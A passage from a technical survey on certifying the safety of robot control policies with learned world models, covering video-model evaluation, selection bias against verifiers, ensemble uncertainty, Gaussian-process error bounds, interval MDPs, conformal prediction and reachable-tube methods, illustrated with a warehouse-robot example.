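On this line, a policy that always fails gets a predicted success rate of 10.5%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 84%. Without recordings of failures in the training data, the prediction for a policy that always fails rises to 18.4%. A model trained mostly on successful grasps tends to predict more of them. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes baseline models that generated successful endings for grasps that had failed. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

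A generated video can look realistic and still show the wrong outcome. For *GigaWorld-1*, people scored runs assembled from 324,000 generated segments, using a scale with a separate grade for videos that looked right but ended wrongly. Following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more for evaluation than short-term visual realism.

All these figures are far too coarse for the warehouse specification. An average error of 7 percentage points is 70 times the permitted crash probability of 0.1%. The real success rates are also uncertain. *PlayWorld* (2026) used 20 real runs per policy, which is fairly typical, and a success rate of 50% measured over 20 runs has a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

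### Unfamiliar conditions

Choromanski and colleagues also tested their simulator on scenes unlike those in the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth as a new background, soft toys near the task or a new object for the robot to handle, and then rebuilt the scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the new background more and the new object the most. Across these four kinds of change (small and large toys counted separately), r was 0.86, and the predicted success rates were again too low. All the policies did badly when the robot had to handle new objects, so there was little difference between them to rank.

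Veo 2 had learned from a very large video collection before it saw any robot data, so it had evidence about toys and cloths that didn't come from the policies under test. A model fitted only to one policy's runs would lack that evidence. The edits also mainly changed what was in the scene, not how things move when the robot touches them. Veo 2 was still weak at simulating contact with small objects, even in familiar scenes, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

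*PlayWorld* tested unfamiliar policies instead. Its model learned from rollouts of a single policy that played with objects on its own, yet r was 0.88 across policies with different designs, training data and tasks. So one policy's data can support predictions about other policies if the first policy tries enough different things, unlike the robot that keeps to the warehouse corridor.

The most persuasive way to use these simulators for safety may be to search for failures. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards and looked for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close it. They reproduced both failures on the real robot with props. Predicted failures are easy to confirm this way, but a simulation without failures is much weaker evidence,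 because the model may have left out the hazard. Choromanski and colleagues mention Wayve's GAIA-3 as parallel work on driving, but results from robot arms on a table don't show how accurate such a model is in traffic, where other drivers react to the car.

### What changes when the verifier chooses the policy

Nobody had optimised the Gemini Robotics or RoboArena policies inside the simulators that evaluated them. This matters because a simulator that is accurate on average can still mislead people who use it to choose between policies. The model in *DreamTrue* is off by 7 points on average but has almost no overall bias. Suppose its errors are independent and normally distributed, and engineers use it to pick the best of 20 equally good policies. The winner will look about 17 points better than it is, because the engineers will have picked the policy that the model overrates most.

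The same thing happens with certificates. Suppose engineers generate 1,000 candidate policies for the warehouse and run a verifier on each. Only five are safe, and all five pass. The verifier also passes 1% of the 995 unsafe candidates, or about ten, because of errors in the learned model it uses. About two thirds of the 15 certificates are therefore false.

The share of a verifier's certificates that are false depends on how rare safe policies are, as well as on how often the verifier passes unsafe ones. If it wrongly passes 1% of unsafe policies, and 500 of 1,000 candidates are safe, about five unsafe policies will pass and about 1% of the certificates will be false.

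This example also assumes that the engineers proposed their candidates without knowing the verifier's errors. In practice they would probably modify a rejected policy and try again. If they allow each unsafe policy 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of passing while still unsafe, about 63% of them will eventually pass, giving about 630 false certificates and five true ones. An optimiser that uses the verifier's result as its training signal can produce false certificates far more efficiently, because it keeps any change that moves the result closer to "safe", whether the change makes the policy safer or exploits an error in the model.

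### Keeping one check out of the selection

A final check with a model and data that were not used in the selection remedies this. Suppose the 15 certified policies go through a second verifier, whose model is learned from separate data and has unrelated errors. If this verifier also passes 1% of unsafe policies, the expected number of unsafe policies left is 0.1, compared with five safe ones. The share of certificates that are false falls from two thirds to about 2%.

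That improvement depends entirely on the two models' errors being unrelated. If both models were trained on runs in the main corridor, both may lack the forklifts, and all ten unsafe policies may pass again. Even if only five pass, half the remaining certificates are false. Fitting a new network to the old data is therefore a weak final check, for the same reason that Kurutach and colleagues couldn't rely on the model in which they had trained their policy.

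Testing policies in real runs avoids the problem of shared model errors. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 runs without a crash support the claim that a policy meets the 0.1% limit. Testing all 15 policies therefore takes at most 45,000 runs, while testing all 1,000 candidates could take three million. A policy that always uses the shortcut would almost certainly crash within the first 20 runs. Policies just above the limit are harder to catch, because each has a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 runs. If all ten unsafe policies were just above the limit, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. About 6,900 runs per policy would reduce that chance to 1%.

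Engineers who adjust a policy after it fails the final check need new data to test it again, as they do when validating a model. Even reporting only the best result introduces a small bias. Ha and Schmidhuber's figure of 1,092 steps in the real game is the highest of five averages, so another 100 runs of the same controller would probably give a slightly lower one.

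## Can a model tell where its own predictions are unreliable?

Real test runs are expensive, so the engineers would like to know in advance which of the model's predictions have no basis in the data. A verifier could then refuse to certify any policy that relies on them. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data could reduce it, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the environment. If a forklift blocks a crossing half the time, the uncertainty about the next trip is aleatoric, because 10,000 recorded trips will reveal the odds but won't make that trip easier to predict. The uncertainty about the unvisited shortcut is epistemic, because the odds there are still unknown.

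Several methods estimate a model's epistemic uncertainty, but they usually compute it from the same rollouts the model was trained on. The method's assumptions determine whether the estimate can indicate a danger that is absent from those rollouts.

### Disagreement between networks

The most common method is to train an ensemble of, say, five networks on the same data, as Kurutach and colleagues did, and treat the networks' disagreement as uncertainty. The predictions agree where data are plentiful, because every network has to fit them, but often differ where there are no data to constrain them.

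However, the networks can agree even where they have no evidence, so disagreement is better at revealing sparse evidence than a complete lack of it. Suppose each network predicts the chance of a crash from the robot's position. The warehouse's 10,000 runs probably contain no crashes, in which case every training example has the answer "no crash" and the easiest function to learn is zero everywhere. All five networks will probably learn it and agree that the shortcut is safe. Training each network on a different random sample of the runs doesn't help, because no sample contains a crash. If one run had ended in a crash in the shortcut, about 63% of such samples would include it, and the networks would disagree sharply.

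Networks that predict the robot's next position can disagree more. But in the recorded runs the robot always moves freely along the floor, and networks with the same architecture and training method tend to learn the same simple rule from this. That rule predicts that the robot will drive straight through the shortcut. The networks' predictions may diverge and give a warning if the shortcut looks unusual to the robot's sensors, but they probably won't if it looks like another stretch of corridor.

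### Penalties and forbidden transitions

Two methods from 2020 use uncertainty to make a policy pessimistic. Both are for offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed data set without trying anything new. Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced MOPO, which trains the policy in a learned model but replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u is the estimated model error and λ sets the size of the penalty. Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced MOReL, which uses a threshold instead. If the networks in an ensemble disagree too much about a transition, MOReL sends the agent to an extra state with a very low reward, which it can never leave.

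MOPO's guarantee assumes that u is at least as large as the model's true error at every state and action. The guarantee can be adapted to crash probabilities. If u is at least the total variation distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions, then

real crash probability ≤ modelled crash probability + the expected sum of γᵗ⁺¹ · u(sₜ, aₜ) over the steps t of a run in the model.

This result is stronger than the bounds for changed policies because it averages over the new policy's runs in the model. Engineers can simulate as many of those runs as they like, and the new policy can differ from the old one by any amount. If a policy takes the shortcut and u is 0.3 there, the bound rises by about 0.3 and the verifier refuses the certificate. But if u is 0 because all the networks agree, the bound is 0 and the verifier issues a false certificate.

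MOReL must similarly assume that its model is close to the truth wherever its test classifies a transition as "known". The policy's own data can't establish either assumption for states the policy never visited. In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. That spread mainly describes randomness in the environment, so it can be small even where the networks have no training data.

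Later methods apply this pessimism differently. LOMPO applies an ensemble penalty to world models that work from camera images. COMBO drops the uncertainty estimate and lowers the estimated value of actions that the data don't support. Experiments by Sims and colleagues using the true dynamics suggest that the penalties may also have helped for reasons unrelated to model error.

### A bound that depends on one unknown number

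Gaussian process regression can provide an explicit error bound. It estimates an unknown function f, such as the extra braking distance at each point x of the warehouse floor, from noisy measurements. The engineers choose a kernel k(x, x′), which describes how closely the values at two points are related. In the widely used squared exponential kernel, a length scale sets how quickly this relation fades with distance. The method then gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every point.

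For a fixed kernel, σ(x) depends only on where the robot took its measurements, not on the values it measured. It therefore has to rise far from the data, whereas ensemble disagreement need not. With a length scale of 1 metre and a kernel height of 1, σ is almost exactly 1 at a point five metres from the corridor where the robot took its measurements.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

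|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β · σ(x) at every point x.

If the regression assumes a noise variance of 1, the factor is

β = B + R · √(ln det(K + I) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Large values of the measurement noise must be about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. K contains the kernel values for every pair of measurement points, and I is the identity matrix. The term with K grows as the robot collects more varied measurements. The engineers know or can compute all of these quantities.

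The difficult part is B, an upper limit on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions built from the kernel. The RKHS norm measures how large and how wiggly a function is. If the kernel has height 1, a single kernel-shaped bump of height h has norm h.

Suppose the shortcut has an oil patch five metres from the corridor, and f is a bump that adds 3 metres to the braking distance at its centre. In the corridor, the bump adds about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is too small for the robot's sensors to detect. The measurements there are consistent with f = 0, which has norm 0, but the true norm is 3. If the engineers assume B = 1 and the noise is small, the bound on the extra braking distance at the oil patch is a little over 1 metre. With B = 3 the bound would be correct, and the verifier would have to allow for 3 extra metres. The verdict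 depends on B, and measuring the corridor more often doesn't help the engineers choose it.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain that finite data generally yield only an underestimate of a function's RKHS norm. The standard kernel method picks the function with the smallest norm among all those that pass through a set of exact measurements, so the true norm can be that value or anything larger.

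### What happens when the number is wrong

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested how a wrong limit affects SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system, such as a robot's controller, by trying one setting after another. SafeOpt should try only settings whose performance is above a safety threshold, and it uses the Gaussian process bound to identify them. The researchers found that all the implementations they knew of replaced β with a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee.

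In one test, the researchers generated 100 functions on the interval from −2 to 2 but took measurements only between 0 and 1. With β = 2, the function left the predicted band somewhere in about 27% of the data sets. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a true norm of 10. For the three versions that use B, the guarantee allows violations in at most 1% of runs.

| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that could not start exploring | Runs with a safety violation | Violations for the worst function |
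|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |

The theorem's guarantee applies to each function separately, and an engineer has only one system, so a low average violation rate is not enough. With B = 2.5, the average was below 1%, but the rate for the worst function was 13 times the limit. Setting B very high for safety isn't a good solution either, because at twice the true norm about two thirds of the runs made no progress.

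Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number for B. They suggest relying instead on a limit on the function's slope, which engineers can sometimes derive from physics.

The kernel can also be wrong. In the 2021 experiments, the bound held in every repetition when both the kernel and B were correct. When the true function varied over shorter distances than the assumed kernel implied, the bound failed more often than the allowed rate of δ = 0.01 for 6 of 50 functions. A version of the theorem that allows for a wrong kernel held every time, but its band averaged about 95 units wide. A function of norm 2, like one that the paper plots, stays between −2 and 2.

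### Attempts to find the limit

Researchers have tried to calculate B in several ways. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) derives a limit by dividing the function's largest value by the kernel's smallest value over the region. This limit can't be valid for every function that a squared exponential kernel can build, because a function that stays between −1 and 1 can have an arbitrarily large norm if it oscillates fast enough. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) describes the practical approach of estimating a lower limit from data and adding a suitable margin. In the oil example the lower limit is about 0, so the margin would have to be the full 3 metres.

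Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, generate many random functions that fit the data and choose B from the largest of their norms. They prove that B is high enough with a stated probability, assuming the true function's norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. But away from the data, the size of the random functions depends on a range of coefficients that the researchers chose.

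Wenzel and colleagues measure the function at increasingly dense points, track how the norm of the fitted function grows, and extrapolate to the norm's final value. Their method needs noise-free measurements across the whole region and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It suits a function that engineers can safely evaluate anywhere, such as a slow control program they want to replace with a fast approximation. In the warehouse, the robot would first have to measure its braking distance throughout the shortcut. In August 2026, *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* still described finding tighter certified limits on the norm as an open problem.

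### Turning uncertainty into a constraint

Gaussian processes are hard to apply to camera images, so robotics researchers mostly use ensembles there. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, developed a safety filter that works inside a learned world model. The model compresses camera images into a short code z, called a latent state, and predicts the next code for each action. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative for codes that show a failure, such as a spilled bag of sweets. The filter then computes a value

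V(z) = min{ℓ(z), the largest V(z′) that any action can reach}.

If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. When the robot's ordinary policy is about to bring V close to zero, the filter replaces the policy's action with the safest one available. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only relative to the data used to build the model and the classifier.

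*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how this filter can fail. The world model's training data had no examples of a simulated car entering a forbidden zone. When the researchers simulated the car driving into it, the model's next image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. That imagined state resembled the training data, so a check for unfamiliar states would not have revealed the error.

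The UNISafe filter estimates how uncertain the world model is about each transition. An ensemble of five or ten small networks predicts a probability distribution for the next code from the current code and action. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the networks' averaged distribution minus the average entropy of their separate distributions. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, the two terms are equal and u is 0, so randomness alone doesn't raise u. UNISafe treats any transition with u above a threshold as a failure, like a spill, and computes V accordingly. The filter then steers the robot away from situations in which it could no longer avoid an uncertain transition.

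Seo and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical calibration method, on recorded runs kept out of training. In a simulated block task, they used 100 such runs. For each run, they found the level that 95% of its steps stayed below, and they took the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as the threshold. A new run from the same source will then, with a probability of at least 95%, have at least 95% of its steps below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar transitions. It does not limit how many dangerous transitions the filter misses, because the calibration runs contain no unfamiliar transitions.

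### How well the constraint works

In the block task, a robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier filter, without uncertainty | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
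| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

When the blocks' size, weight and friction varied, the failure rates were 52%, 49% and 22%. UNISafe also did better than a version that used MOPO's measure of uncertainty, which failed in 25% of runs on the standard task. A filter trained with COMBO's method failed in 41%, no better than having no filter, though COMBO was not designed for this purpose.

A policy trained with LOMPO's penalty failed in 63% of runs on the standard task and 95% on the varied one. Adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%, but many more runs ran out of time. The penalty probably did less partly because a large enough predicted reward can outweigh it, whereas a constraint can't be traded for reward.

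Seo and colleagues had a real robot playing Jenga replay 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the earlier filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The effect is large, but the blocks were always in the same arrangement, and the test didn't measure whether the robot could still complete its task.

In the simulated car tests, the uncertainty estimate mattered most when the training data didn't include the danger zone. With 1,000 careful training runs and no random ones, the earlier filter's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, was 50%, no better than chance, while UNISafe reached 84%. With 500 random runs added, some of which entered the danger zone, both filters reached 97%. So an ensemble can detect a danger absent from its data, at least when the danger zone looks different from everywhere the car has been. The warehouse shortcut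 is a harder case, because its floor may look familiar and the danger is a forklift that arrives later.

The ensemble also learns from the world model's codes. If the model gives an empty passage and one with a distant forklift the same code, the networks receive identical inputs, so their disagreement is the same for both. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even for transitions that the filter classes as familiar, and that the filter doesn't guarantee safety. The filter's 20% failure rate in the block task is 200 times the warehouse's permitted crash rate.

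### Where an imperfect warning is enough

An estimate that catches most errors is useful if missing one leaves the engineers no worse off than they would be without the estimate. A robot can slow down or call a person when the networks disagree. Seo and colleagues add a rule that stops the robot if even the safest available action is too uncertain. In one test, the robot kept working after they changed the colour of a Jenga block but stopped when the images differed greatly from its training data. Stopping must also be safe, which it may not be in a lane used by forklifts.

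Disagreement can also guide data collection, as it did when Bhamidipaty and colleagues repaired their maze models. If disagreement is low in a place where the predictions are wrong, the engineers collect data somewhat less efficiently, but they can still discover the error later.

In a safety proof, a single undetected model error can produce a false certificate. Suppose the model wrongly shows 1,000 dangerous routes as safe, and the uncertainty estimate flags 95% of them, leaving 50 unflagged. An optimiser barred from flagged routes will choose one of those 50 if it looks faster than the safe alternatives, and the verifier will certify it. Optimising under an uncertainty constraint therefore favours the errors that the constraint misses.

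The engineers can prove that a policy stays below the uncertainty threshold in the model. To conclude anything about the warehouse, they also need to know how large the model's error can be below that threshold. Ensemble disagreement is not an error probability, so they would have to compare predictions with real outcomes on unflagged transitions from the new policy. As with the averaged bound for an unchanged policy, certifying the 0.1% limit this way would take at least as many real runs as testing the policy directly.

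## Which bounds hold in states that no rollout has reached?

Ensemble disagreement is not a proven upper bound on the true error. Other methods prove a bound, and engineers can apply them even to a warehouse shortcut that no rollout has entered. Samari and colleagues sort these guarantees by their source: statistics on samples, a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can vary, or known structure in its equations. Because the rollouts contain no data from the shortcut, the bound there depends almost entirely on what the chosen method assumes.

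### Intervals in place of single probabilities

An interval MDP gives each transition probability a range instead of a single value. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard way to learn one. For each state, action and next state, the engineers count how often the action led to that next state and compute a confidence interval for the probability, as they would for a biased coin. If the data contain no trial of an action in a state, every interval for that state and action is [0, 1].

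The verifier then assumes the worst case. Let W(s) be the worst-case crash probability from state s, with W = 1 for a crash. For any other state,

W(s) = the largest value of Σ P(s′) · W(s′) over all next-state distributions P that the intervals allow.

The verifier repeats this calculation for all states until the values settle.

To get an overall confidence of 1 − δ, the engineers divide δ by the number of intervals and compute each interval at that stricter level. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals allow the real environment, and W is a valid bound for every policy at once. The engineers can therefore optimise the policy after fitting the intervals and still rely on the proof.

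Suppose the warehouse has 1,000 states, one of which is "crashed", and five actions. That makes five million intervals, each computed at level 0.00000001 if δ is 0.05. For a policy that always takes the unvisited shortcut, the worst-case crash probability is 1, so the verifier does not issue the certificate. It would not issue one even if the shortcut were empty, because the data would be the same.

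For the corridor robot, the unknown shortcut matters very little. If the slip comes from the policy's own random choice of action, the engineers know its probability, and even if the robot always crashed in the shortcut, that would add only 0.00001 to the bound. The corridor itself adds far more. Suppose the robot made the same 100 moves in all 10,000 runs, always with the same results. Each interval allows a different result with a probability of 0.0019, and the verifier must count that result as a crash. Over 100 moves, the bound comes to 17%, 170 times the limit of 0.1%.

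The engineers would need about 1.9 million runs to bring this bound down to 0.1%, while a direct test would need 3,000. The number of runs is higher by a factor of 100 because the verifier uses the worst case at each of the 100 moves separately, and by another factor of about six because the confidence is spread over five million intervals.

The proof also depends on the list of possible next states. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for a wide class of specifications about behaviour over time, verification reduces to ordinary MDP analysis if every interval has either an upper limit of 0 or a lower limit above 0. The interval [0, 1] doesn't meet this condition. Many methods therefore assume that the engineers know in advance which next states are possible, as Schnitzer and colleagues point out. If the engineers take that list from corridor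 data without crashes, crashes have probability 0 in every environment the intervals allow, so even the verifier's worst case includes no crashes with forklifts.

### Sharing evidence between states

Known structure makes the intervals much narrower. If the engineers know that all 100 moves along the corridor follow the same probabilities, they can pool the counts, so 10,000 runs provide a million samples of one transition. With only 50 unknown probabilities in the whole building, the bound for the corridor falls from 17% to about 0.08%, which meets the specification. But if the engineers also declare that the shortcut follows the corridor's probabilities, the shortcut's intervals become just as narrow, and the verifier issues a false certificate for the policy that always takes the shortcut.

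Schnitzer and colleagues extend pooling to probabilities that are related but not equal. In their example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. Its chance of success at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the engineers know the coefficients v₁ and v₂ but not the channels' reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. Each interval learned from data restricts the possible pairs (θ₁, θ₂), which in turn restricts the probabilities at every other position.

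Suppose one position has coefficients (0.8, 0.2) and the data show that its success probability is between 0.70 and 0.72, while another has coefficients (0.2, 0.8) and a probability between 0.50 and 0.52. At a third position with coefficients (0.5, 0.5), the probability is the average of these two, so it must be between 0.60 and 0.62 even if the rover has never been there.

With 100,000 simulated runs and 99.9% confidence, pooling equal probabilities alone gave a lower limit of 0 on the success probability in all three versions of the rover task. Using the formulas raised these limits to 0.49, 0.62 and 0.60, each within about 0.04 of the corresponding upper limit.

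If the formulas are right, the probability that no pair (θ₁, θ₂) satisfies all the intervals is at most δ. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore treat this outcome as evidence that the formulas are wrong.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes the state by several variables and learns the uncertainty about each variable's changes separately. A combination that no rollout contained, such as late brakes and a blocked crossing, can then get a narrow uncertainty interval. The method bounds worst-case performance after any number of interactions, but the engineers must know the state space and which variables influence which.

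### An error radius from calibration runs

Conformal prediction, which Seo and colleagues used to set their uncertainty threshold, can also give an error radius from a model's errors on runs kept out of training. Suppose engineers record the largest error in predicted position for each of 99 such calibration runs. If the next run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so with a probability of at least 90% it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. With n calibration runs and a permitted failure rate of α, the radius is the calibration error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

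This argument needs no assumption about the model or the environment's dynamics, but the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. Independent runs of one policy in an unchanged warehouse are exchangeable with each other, but not with a run of a different policy.

Suppose the radius from the corridor runs is 8 centimetres. In the shortcut, the model predicts that the robot will drive on for ten metres, but the robot hits a forklift. The radius is still 8 centimetres there, because the engineers computed it from the corridor errors alone. An interval MDP would give the probability interval [0, 1] there.

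If the old and new policies' distributions over whole runs differ by at most d in total variation distance, the probability of staying within the radius falls by at most d. But small changes at each step add up over a run. If the new policy has a 1% chance of picking a different action at each of 100 steps, it will do so at least once in 63% of runs, so a 90% guarantee could fall to 27%.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine conformal prediction with verification. A neural network predicts the state t steps after a given start under the policy. Around each prediction they draw a region with the conformal radius for that step, and they count the start as verified if none of the regions touches an unsafe state. Let v be the share of N randomly drawn starting states that pass. Their theorem says that the probability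 of a safe run is at least

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

They used 1,000 calibration runs, 2,000 starting states, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every start passes, the formula guarantees only an 83% probability of avoiding a crash, so the crash probability could be as high as 17%. A smaller α would improve the guarantee, but α = 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration runs and a radius nearly as large as the worst error among them.

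The theorem also assumes that the 90% guarantee holds for each individual starting state, but standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. The average is enough for a simpler bound. A crash requires either a start whose regions touch an unsafe state or a run that leaves its regions. If every tested start passes, these have probabilities of at most about 3% and 10%, so the probability of a crash is at most about 13%.

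Ma and colleagues train the policy and the model together. They start with random actions and collect new runs with the latest policy in every round, so the model's data change as the policy does. They tested this in seven simulated settings, including cart-poles, drones and lane following. On the cart-pole, the safety guarantees for policies from five existing methods were useless beyond 20 steps, while the guarantees for their own policies stayed high for at least 50 steps, or two and a half seconds. For the drones, policies from two of the existing methods also passed verification over long horizons, but only because the drones had learned to stay almost in place.

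### When the data determine the policy

Optimising a policy in a learned model creates a further problem, because the recorded runs then influence which states the robot will meet. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. In their main example, protein design, a researcher measures how well some proteins work, fits a model to the results and uses it to design a better protein. The laws of chemistry don't change, but the new protein comes from a distribution that depends partly on the measurements.

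Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration errors. The weight of an input x is

(probability of x under the new distribution) / (probability of x under the old distribution).

Because the new distribution depends on the data, the method computes the weight of each recorded input as if that input had been the test case and the new input had been in the data set. For the warehouse, this would mean repeating the policy optimisation for each recorded run. The method also tries every possible outcome for the new input and keeps those whose error is not unusually large compared with the weighted errors. The resulting set contains the true outcome with the promised probability for any prediction method and any number of measurements.

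Suppose the input in the warehouse example is the route and, for simplicity, the new policy is fixed in advance. It always uses the shortcut, which the old policy entered with a probability of 0.00001, so corridor runs have a weight of 0 and shortcut runs have a weight of 100,000. If no recorded run entered the shortcut, all the weight falls on the new run and the radius is infinite. A finite 90% radius requires nine recorded shortcut runs, and the old policy would need about 900,000 runs to produce them.

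The theorem requires the old distribution to give a positive probability to everything the new one can produce. If an interlock had always blocked the shortcut, the shortcut would have zero probability under the old distribution and the guarantee would be lost, as it would be with Ross and Bagnell's ratio c.

### Two systems that fit the same observations

In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask what any method can prove about a plan that reaches states outside the data. They consider a fixed sequence of control inputs, such as the short blocks of movements that some robot policies produce. Engineers have a simulator and a few observed transitions of the real system, with a known limit on the measurement error. From these, they want to compute a reachable tube, a series of regions, one for each time step, that is certain to contain the real trajectory.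 The plan is safe if none of these regions touches an obstacle.

Let r(z) be the model error, the real next state minus the simulator's prediction, for a state and input z. Huang and colleagues start with a smooth function r₀ that agrees with all the observations. They then choose a point z* that the plan passes through, with no observation and no other point of the plan nearby, and construct two systems with the errors

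r₀(z) + a · φ(z) and r₀(z) − a · φ(z).

The function φ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at z* and falls to 0 before it reaches any observation, so both systems fit the data perfectly. When the plan reaches z*, their next states are 2a apart. A region that contains both must extend a distance of at least a to either side of its centre. Nothing in the data limits a, so no finite region is wide enough for every system that fits the data.

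This leads to what they call a trilemma. Once a plan enters an area without data, no deterministic method can have all of these properties:

- Its tube contains the true trajectory of every system that fits the data.
- Its tube has a finite width.
- It assumes nothing about the model error away from the observations.

The trilemma concerns positions, which can be arbitrarily far apart, whereas probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. But interval MDPs involve a similar trade-off when they return [0, 1], which is correct but gives no information. Unweighted conformal prediction keeps a finite radius, but the true trajectory can fall outside that radius.

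Assuming that the model error is smooth and bounded makes a finite tube possible, but not an arbitrarily narrow one. Huang and colleagues prove that the half-width at the end of the plan is at least

a · g − C · a²,

where g is the factor by which the dynamics magnify a small difference between z* and the end, C limits the effect of curvature, and a must be small enough for both systems to meet the smoothness conditions. For linear dynamics, C is 0. For the unsteered robot (x′ = 1.2x), an uncertainty of 1 centimetre becomes more than 6 centimetres after ten steps.

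### A tube that widens with distance

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, ForeReach, gives up the third property. The engineers must supply a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the model error can change with each component of the state and input. The simplest version is

|r(z) − r(z′)| ≤ L · |z − z′|.

ForeReach first compares every pair of observations. If two measured errors differ by more than L times the distance between the observations plus twice the noise limit, the data contradict the assumptions and ForeReach issues no certificate. Otherwise, each observation limits the error at every other point to the measured value plus or minus L times the distance, with an allowance for noise. ForeReach combines these limits and adds the remaining range of errors to the simulator's prediction at each step, which gives a tube of possible states. It issues a certificate only if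 the tube avoids every obstacle and stays inside the area for which the engineers declared L.

In the oil-patch example, the simulator's braking distance is right in the corridor but 3 metres too short at the patch, five metres away. If the engineers set L to 0.1 metres per metre, the bound at the patch is half a metre, which is too small. The true value of L for that patch is about 1.8, which gives a bound of 9 metres. This bound is correct but three times as wide as necessary. A Gaussian process with the correct kernel and norm gave a bound of about 3 metres, because it assumes more about the shape of the function.

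ForeReach is better suited to friction than to forklifts. It assumes that the real system is deterministic apart from measurement error, which rules out forklifts that come and go at random. A collision also changes the robot's motion abruptly, which would require a very large Lipschitz constant L.

### What happened with plans outside the data

Huang and colleagues tested ForeReach on two simulated systems, a point mass and a vehicle with six state variables. Some plans followed a corridor that the observations covered, while others entered an area without observations. One of the alternatives they compared it with was global calibration, which fits a single error limit to all the observations and applies it everywhere.

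For the point mass, global calibration certified every plan outside the data, even though none of its tubes contained the true trajectory and half of the plans hit an obstacle. ForeReach certified none of these plans, but it did certify 99.8% of the safe plans in the corridor.

The next table gives results for the vehicle with 25 and 400 observations. The middle columns show how many completed tubes contained the true trajectory for plans outside the data. The last columns show how many safe corridor plans each method certified.

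| Method | True trajectory in tube, 25 | True trajectory in tube, 400 | Safe plans certified, 25 | Safe plans certified, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global calibration | 42% | 4.5% | 7% | 98% |
| Separate calibration for each region | 42% | 90% | 7% | 7% |
| Gaussian process, two standard deviations | 7% | 1.5% | 96% | 100% |
| Earlier Lipschitz method | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ForeReach | 100% | 100% | 49% | 98% |

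More data made global calibration worse outside the corridor, because the additional observations all came from inside it and narrowed the tube without adding evidence about the area outside. ForeReach's 100% applies only to the few plans for which it completed a tube. With 400 observations, it stopped on 95% of the plans outside the data because the tube left the declared area, and it refused the other 5% because the tube came too close to an obstacle.

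The researchers also tried a published conformal method that allows for a shift between calibration and deployment, with some of its parts simplified. With up to 100 observations, its radius was always infinite. With 200 or 400, the radius was finite, but the upper bound on the failure probability was about 31, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

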